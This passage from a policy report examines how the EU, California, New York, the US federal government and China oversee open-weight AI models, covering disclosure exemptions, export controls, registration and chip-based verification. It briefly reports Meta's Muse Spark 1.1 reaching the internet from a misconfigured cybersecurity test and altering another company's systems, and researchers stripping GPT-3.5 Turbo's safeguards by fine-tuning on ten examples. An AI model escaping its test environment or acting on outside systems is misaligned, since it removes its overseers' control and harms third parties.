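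The exclusion soon looked temporary. At the same preview, officials told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

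The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the final version covered open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the preview had also largely left out open-source developers, so the companies that any exclusion of open models would affect most had the least information about it.

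Supporters of the exclusion argue that open models promote competition, and that reviewing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning. This reply is rather weak, since the company running a closed model can close the account of anyone who does so. A better answer is that reviewers can test abilities as well as safeguards. A model that can build working exploits can still do so after somebody removes its refusals, so the results of ability tests remain useful.

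MacCarthy's strongest example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing because a testing company had misconfigured the test environment. It then altered another company's systems. In August Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. As Axios described the framework, that decision would have exempted version 1.2 from the review.

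An open-weight developer can fix the problems reviewers find only if the review happens before release. Thirty days' notice would also give defenders time to prepare. The voluntary review would still miss many of the strongest open models, because Chinese developers have little reason to take part. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

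### Who owes what to whom

The table covers only rules about models. Companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU may have separate duties under other parts of the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York, from January 2027 | Federal review, as previewed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | A data summary to the public. Unless exempt, documents to the AI Office and to companies building on the model. With systemic risk, also incident reports to the AI Office | Above 10²⁶ operations, a model report to the public and incident reports to the state. If large, also a risk framework and risk summaries | Much the same as California, plus an ownership statement to the state if large | Early access for the government, if the model is closed and the developer volunteers |
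| Modifier | The same as a base developer, mostly for the changes only, if they used over a third of the original compute | Apparently nothing, unless their own training passes 10²⁶ operations. The older data law may apply | Apparently nothing, unless their own training passes 10²⁶ operations | Nothing specified |
| Host | Nothing for hosting alone | Nothing for hosting alone | Nothing for hosting alone | Nothing specified |
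| User | Nothing | Nothing, but may report incidents to the state | Nothing, but may report incidents to the state | Nothing specified |

The two bottom rows are nearly empty. None of these rules requires the adoption reports that Bommasani and colleagues suggested for hosts.

### Does an exemption reward openness or reduce scrutiny?

The EU justifies its open-source exemption by arguing that open models help research and the European economy, and that developers who publish the weights, the design and instructions for use are already highly transparent. The Commission accepts that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so open developers must still publish a summary of it.

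The same reasoning applies to test results, but the EU did not use it there. The exemption frees developers from documenting their own tests, and overseers can't recover the results from the weights. The 2025 transparency index found that the most influential open developers also volunteer little information about risk.

Companies that build on exempt models also lose their right under the Act to an account of the model's abilities and limits. The exemption still requires developers to publish some information on both, but a paragraph in a model card may be enough.

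The public loses less from the exemption, because the technical documentation would have gone only to regulators, and only on request. The exemption also doesn't cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which currently include many of the most capable. That protection will weaken as developers learn to train stronger models with less computing power, unless the Commission lowers the threshold or designates more models individually.

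The exemption probably persuades few companies to release their weights. Documentation costs little compared with training a large model, and a company that gives its model away has usually weighed much bigger commercial questions. The exemption more plausibly affects the choice of licence, since a developer that already plans a release can avoid two duties by choosing Apache 2.0 over custom terms. That choice makes the model easier to reuse but does not help get its test results published. But for a university or small laboratory without a compliance department, the saving could determine whether a release is worthwhile.

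California largely avoids this dispute because it requires so little of smaller developers. An open developer can put the required facts in a model card it would write anyway, so it hardly needs an exemption. The EU could similarly ask exempt developers for one more page listing the tests they ran before release and the results, which even a small laboratory could manage.

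## Why transparency is harder to enforce across borders

A regulator can fine a company in its own country, search its offices and question its staff. It has far fewer options with a company on another continent, and most of the leading open-weight developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, are in China. The EU's disclosure duties apply to them because the AI Act covers anyone who supplies a model in the EU, wherever they are based, but a regulator that writes to them may not get a reply.

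### A developer with no local office

When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and what it had used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, and the authority still didn't know what was in the training data.

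Under the AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it supplies a general-purpose model there. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years and hand them to the AI Office on request. But a developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption needs a representative only if its model has systemic risk. The rule probably covers the largest Chinese models but not the smaller ones that people run at home.

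If a developer appointed no representative and ignored the AI Office, the Commission could fine it. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce a European fine, so the Commission would have to collect it from a Chinese developer's assets or income in Europe. The Commission has some leverage over a company that sells API access to European businesses, because that company has customers to lose. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China has much less reason to cooperate.

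A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The AI Office could then turn to any company that sells in the EU a product built on such a model, but that company wouldn't know what Tencent had trained the model on.

Chinese developers sometimes choose to work with foreign overseers, but because they do so voluntarily, they can decide what to show and when to stop. Moonshot let the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before releasing the weights, and Zhipu staff helped write a risk framework for open-weight models. But no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice, in August 2025.

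### One model under several sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and 1.5 trillion weights, and the model ranks twelfth in the world. EU regulators would presume it has systemic risk, which triggers the heaviest duties. In California and New York, it would fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so their frontier laws would require nothing. It would also be unrestricted under the rules China proposed in October 2026. But if the model had ranked ninth before release, the company would have needed an export licence to publish the weights, even if its size and training compute were the same.

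These governments also collect information mainly for their own use. A safety institute in London or Tokyo has no right to the documents that developers give the EU's AI Office or California, or to the export registrations that China now collects.

Developers can face conflicting laws. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If that covers requests from the AI Office, a Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission before providing data that European law required it to share.

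### What a penalty can reach

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. A similar letter to Zhipu could not have stopped the use of GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded it.

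Regulators can fix a missing disclosure more easily than a dangerous release. A company that loses a case in 2028 can still publish the training summary it owed in 2026, and it will apply to every copy and derivative of the model. But by then most people will have switched to newer models.

A trade blacklist does little to make a foreign developer more transparent, as the US experience with Zhipu shows. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the Chinese company to its Entity List, so anyone who exports American technology to it needs a licence. Seventeen months later Zhipu released GLM-5.2, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model from Hugging Face to find out what it could do. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models Zhipu releases, and Zhipu gains nothing by disclosing more.

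### The American debate over Chinese models

In July 2026, US officials threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions. They accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling leading American models. The threats came amid a wider discussion of whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models.

More blacklisting would have the same weakness it had with Zhipu. Making American hosts liable for the Chinese models they run would have much more effect, because the hosts have offices, customers and lawyers in the United States. Most would probably drop the models. But hosts also hold the best records of how Americans use these models, and companies with their own servers could download the weights and keep running the models without sending requests through a host.

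An official advisory against Chinese models would be the easiest measure to adopt, but it would not be legally binding. Companies with strict compliance departments would follow it, while others might keep using the models and become even less willing to admit it. American companies already have political reasons not to disclose that they use Chinese models.

The frontier-model review framework that officials previewed on 4 August placed no restrictions on open models after release. In a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese models, 179 AI companies had made the commercial cost of restrictions clear. Officials presumably also held back because a ban on files that people already have is hard to enforce.

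Export controls can still have an effect before a developer publishes the weights. Khawam argues that they work only at certain chokepoints, and publication is the most obvious one. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but it did not cover weights that developers had already published. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule that May.

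Governments can also control the chips that developers need for training, but these controls are slow and some chips still get through. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months before US authorities broke it up. DeepSeek trained its R1 model under chip restrictions. Even where chip controls work, they affect who can train a model but give overseers very little information about the models that companies do train.

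A government can intervene before a model's weights are published only if the developer is in its territory. Only the Chinese government can do so for Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek.

### China's draft export list

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. The list has 40 new entries, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries would ban 14 of the 40 and restrict 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

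Officials had been discussing such rules since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft is much closer to light registration, at least for open models.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, explains the draft controls' thresholds for large language models. The controls restrict a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. They don't apply to technology that is already public, such as technology a company has released as open source or described in a paper. Rong applied these rules to four models.

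| Model | Condition it meets | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion weights | None for the open version, which is already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion weights | None for the open version, which is already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion weights | Restricted, because the model is closed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Global top ten, with 1.6 trillion weights | None, because the weights are already public |

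Some of these conditions are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, but usually only the developer knows how much compute it used. Whether a model is in the top ten depends on which ranking the ministry uses. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, but it ranks 29th in blind votes by ordinary users.

The draft export rules could cover a model of any size because of its training data. They would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and restrict exports of models trained on important data, a less sensitive category. They would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws with AI. It is hard to tell from these descriptions alone whether either of these last two controls covers a general model such as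 GLM-5.3, which can build exploits although Zhipu sells it mainly as a coding model.

China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, disagree about what counts as exporting a model. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Chinese commerce ministry's answers to questions about a draft that would add AI to its list of export-controlled technologies. According to the ministry, letting a foreigner use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app would not count as an export. Installing the same model on servers abroad would, though a company that ran those servers itself could get an automatic licence. In June, the US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite view, treating access to a hosted model as requiring an export licence.

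Developers could still export restricted models from China if they had a licence. The ministry promises to license open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as the developer reports the export. The exemption for public technology covers models that have already been released, but a new model is not public until somebody releases it. Developers of the largest open models would therefore need a licence for each new one, even if they got it immediately.

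### What Beijing learns

The restrictions depend on a final list, but registration began on the day of the announcement and lasts until that list takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce, stating the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and amount of money involved. Exports that were already under way must also be registered. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

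The duty covers selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that the duty goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and company sales.

The Manus case shows why the Chinese government wants to know about such deals early. Manus, which developed an AI agent, moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. According to Rong, Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the government ordered the companies to cancel the purchase, and in August Manus said it was independent again. With a registration system,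 the ministry could have learned of the sale before Meta announced it.

The system's first reported users are DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that both had registered and had completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. It did not name the models or the foreign licensees. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, took the news from the same account, so the English report does not independently confirm the Chinese one.

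Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models before the company registered, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. But because of the registrations, the ministry now presumably knows which models the two companies licensed abroad, to whom and for what purpose, which is information foreign overseers lack. If DeepSeek licensed an unpublished model to a telephone company in another country, the ministry would have a record of the deal, while that country's safety institute might never hear of it.

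Registration gives the ministry less information about an open release, because nobody can list everyone who will download the weights. Its main benefit is advance notice. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the registration rule was in force. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, well above the draft's limit. If an open licence counts as licensing a technology for use abroad, as the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations suggest, Moonshot should have registered the model before releasing it. The ministry would then have known about the release before CAISI or the AI Office could download the weights.

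The main items on the registration form don't include training data or the results of safety tests. But a developer must examine its model's training data to tell whether the model falls under the rules on core and important data, and the ministry could ask to see its findings. This might give Chinese officials a fuller account of a model's sources than Alibaba or DeepSeek has given the public.

The announcement contains no plan to publish the registrations or share them with other governments. The ministry says it wants to learn about demand for technology exports and prevent potential risks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to national security and competition with Washington. Registration makes developers more visible to their own government but gives no information to the people who run their models in other countries.

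### An accusation that outsiders cannot check

In the dispute over Kimi K3, the American and Chinese governments had no accepted way to settle the facts. American officials said Moonshot had distilled American models. The Chinese government first responded directly to the accusation in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July and translated by CSET. It argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

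Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights at about the same time, but comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, so the release could not settle the matter. Any proof is probably in Moonshot's training data or in the American companies' records of who sent them millions of questions. Moonshot has little reason to open its data to a government that is threatening it with sanctions. The American companies compete with Moonshot, and their records contain customers' private requests.

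Gomes thinks chips could provide evidence that both sides would accept. FlexHEG, a proposed security system for AI chips, would put a small processor inside a tamper-proof case to monitor how someone uses the chip. It could certify, for example, that a company had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model. A group of governments could set the rules together, so that none controlled the system alone.

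Such a certificate would be useful for laws that depend on compute. The AI Office could check whether a Chinese model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations without having to trust the developer's figure, and the Chinese ministry could do the same for its own threshold. The certificate wouldn't settle the Kimi K3 dispute, because the records Gomes proposes for large training runs would show the chips involved and measured quantities such as the amount of compute, but not who had written the training text.

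Older chips without the system would remain in use for years, as Gomes acknowledges. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and TSMC makes them, so a few companies could block the system. China would also have to trust chips designed in America, or the United States would have to accept certificates from Chinese ones. Existing hardware protections run mostly on ordinary processors. In a test with DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average about 12 times faster, so the protected processors are practical only for small models.

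One rule Gomes suggests is also hard to reconcile with open weights. It would require the most capable models to run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. A developer could still publish the files, but people could no longer copy them and run them wherever they liked, which is much of what makes an open-weight model useful. For the largest models, the proposal seems closer to restriction than the paper's title suggests.

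### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

Gomes opposes simple restrictions because he expects them to reduce visibility. His argument starts with the shortage of computing power. Only 39 countries host a public cloud region, and only 30 have one with the graphics chips that large models need. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so they must use someone else's weights or send their data to a foreign company.

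If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to get copies through informal channels, depend more on foreign clouds, or switch to providers outside Western regulation. Use would then move from places where auditors can see at least some of it to places where they can see very little. Gomes concludes that restriction may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

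The outcome depends on what else a government provides. For example, subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more users where auditors can monitor them, though people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers distributing weights widely and building checks into the chips.

Whether restricting a foreign model reduces danger depends on who keeps using it. Suppose 100 American companies use a Chinese model through American hosts, and the US government makes the hosts drop it. Sixty of the companies switch to another model and 40 run the weights privately. The model now has 60 per cent fewer users, but the hosts no longer have records of any of its use. If the 40 are hospitals and banks, the restriction has probably reduced the danger as well as the visibility. If they include most of the companies with something to hide, the authorities can no longer see the users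 they most needed to watch.

Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting open weights makes oversight worse. The smuggling cases involved chips, which are a different product from model weights and have different buyers. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Many such tools are hosted services, so the companies that run them can keep records even if the employer doesn't know about the use. Nobody has measured how many users of an open-weight model would continue using it privately after a ban.

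Like MacCarthy, Gomes argues that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's API. But OpenAI could at least see the fine-tuning job and the account that submitted it.

In contrast to Gomes, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against releasing the weights of the most capable tier of models, because once the weights are out, the original model's safety matters less than whether anyone can still control what others make from it.

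The two positions are closer than they appear, because MAIAM would keep the weights of less capable models open. Much of Gomes's argument about poorer countries concerns models small enough to run on ordinary servers. Restricting those models would badly hurt a ministry in a country with few chips, and people could easily hide them anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware, so restricting models of its size would affect fewer users and remove more of the danger.

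The main disagreement is about whether restriction can work when only some countries adopt it. If the United States banned the release of its most capable models and China didn't, developers elsewhere could still publish theirs. American overseers would have the same gaps in their knowledge of foreign models, and fewer American open models to study. Gomes is right that no single jurisdiction can contain open weights. An agreement between the United States and China would weaken that objection considerably, because their developers train nearly all of the most capable models.

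### What overseers can do without permission

Foreign governments can test open-weight models more independently than closed ones. CAISI, the British institute and Japan's institute all tested Zhipu's models without a treaty or a Chinese court order. If ERNIE 5.0 remains closed, they will have to rely on its hosted service or on Baidu's cooperation to test it.

Yuyuan Tantian makes a similar argument in defence of the Chinese rules. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing its safety takes far fewer, so research groups and governments that could never train such a model can still examine one. The account presents this as a reply to the American view that advanced AI is safe only if few people control it. The argument suits China, whose companies lead in open models, but the tests of GLM-5.2 support it.

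A few companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so an institute with good contacts at five or six Chinese developers could ask about most of the models that worry it. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* against treating DeepSeek as the whole of China's open-weight industry, and urge policymakers to study how people use these models. A foreign institute can't learn this by testing model files. It needs information from hosts and companies in its own country, where its government does have legal power.

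This advantage lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. They have good reasons to continue. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes open development and rapid deployment as China's way of competing despite limits on its access to chips. But Chinese officials considered keeping the strongest future models at home, and a government that issues licences automatically can also stop issuing them. If it did, foreign overseers would lose their best source of evidence about Chinese models, and the disclosure laws described above would not replace it.

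### The US–China talks

After President Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin discussions on AI, according to China Money Network. Axios reported that Washington had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. If an open-weight model caused serious damage in both countries, officials could use the channel to compare what they knew. The reported terms do not specify which incidents either government must report or what it must reveal about the model involved.

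Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The announced terms do not require either government to share its test results or registrations, or developers in one country to answer questions from the other.

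Export controls could also make the talks harder. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, warned that Washington might soon answer the Chinese draft with restrictions of its own. A limited exchange would probably have the best chance of surviving such a dispute. For example, before a large open-weight release, each government could tell the other whether its experts had tested the model for cyberattack abilities. China's registration system would give its ministry the advance notice this requires, but the United States has only a voluntary review, and the version previewed in August didn't cover open models.
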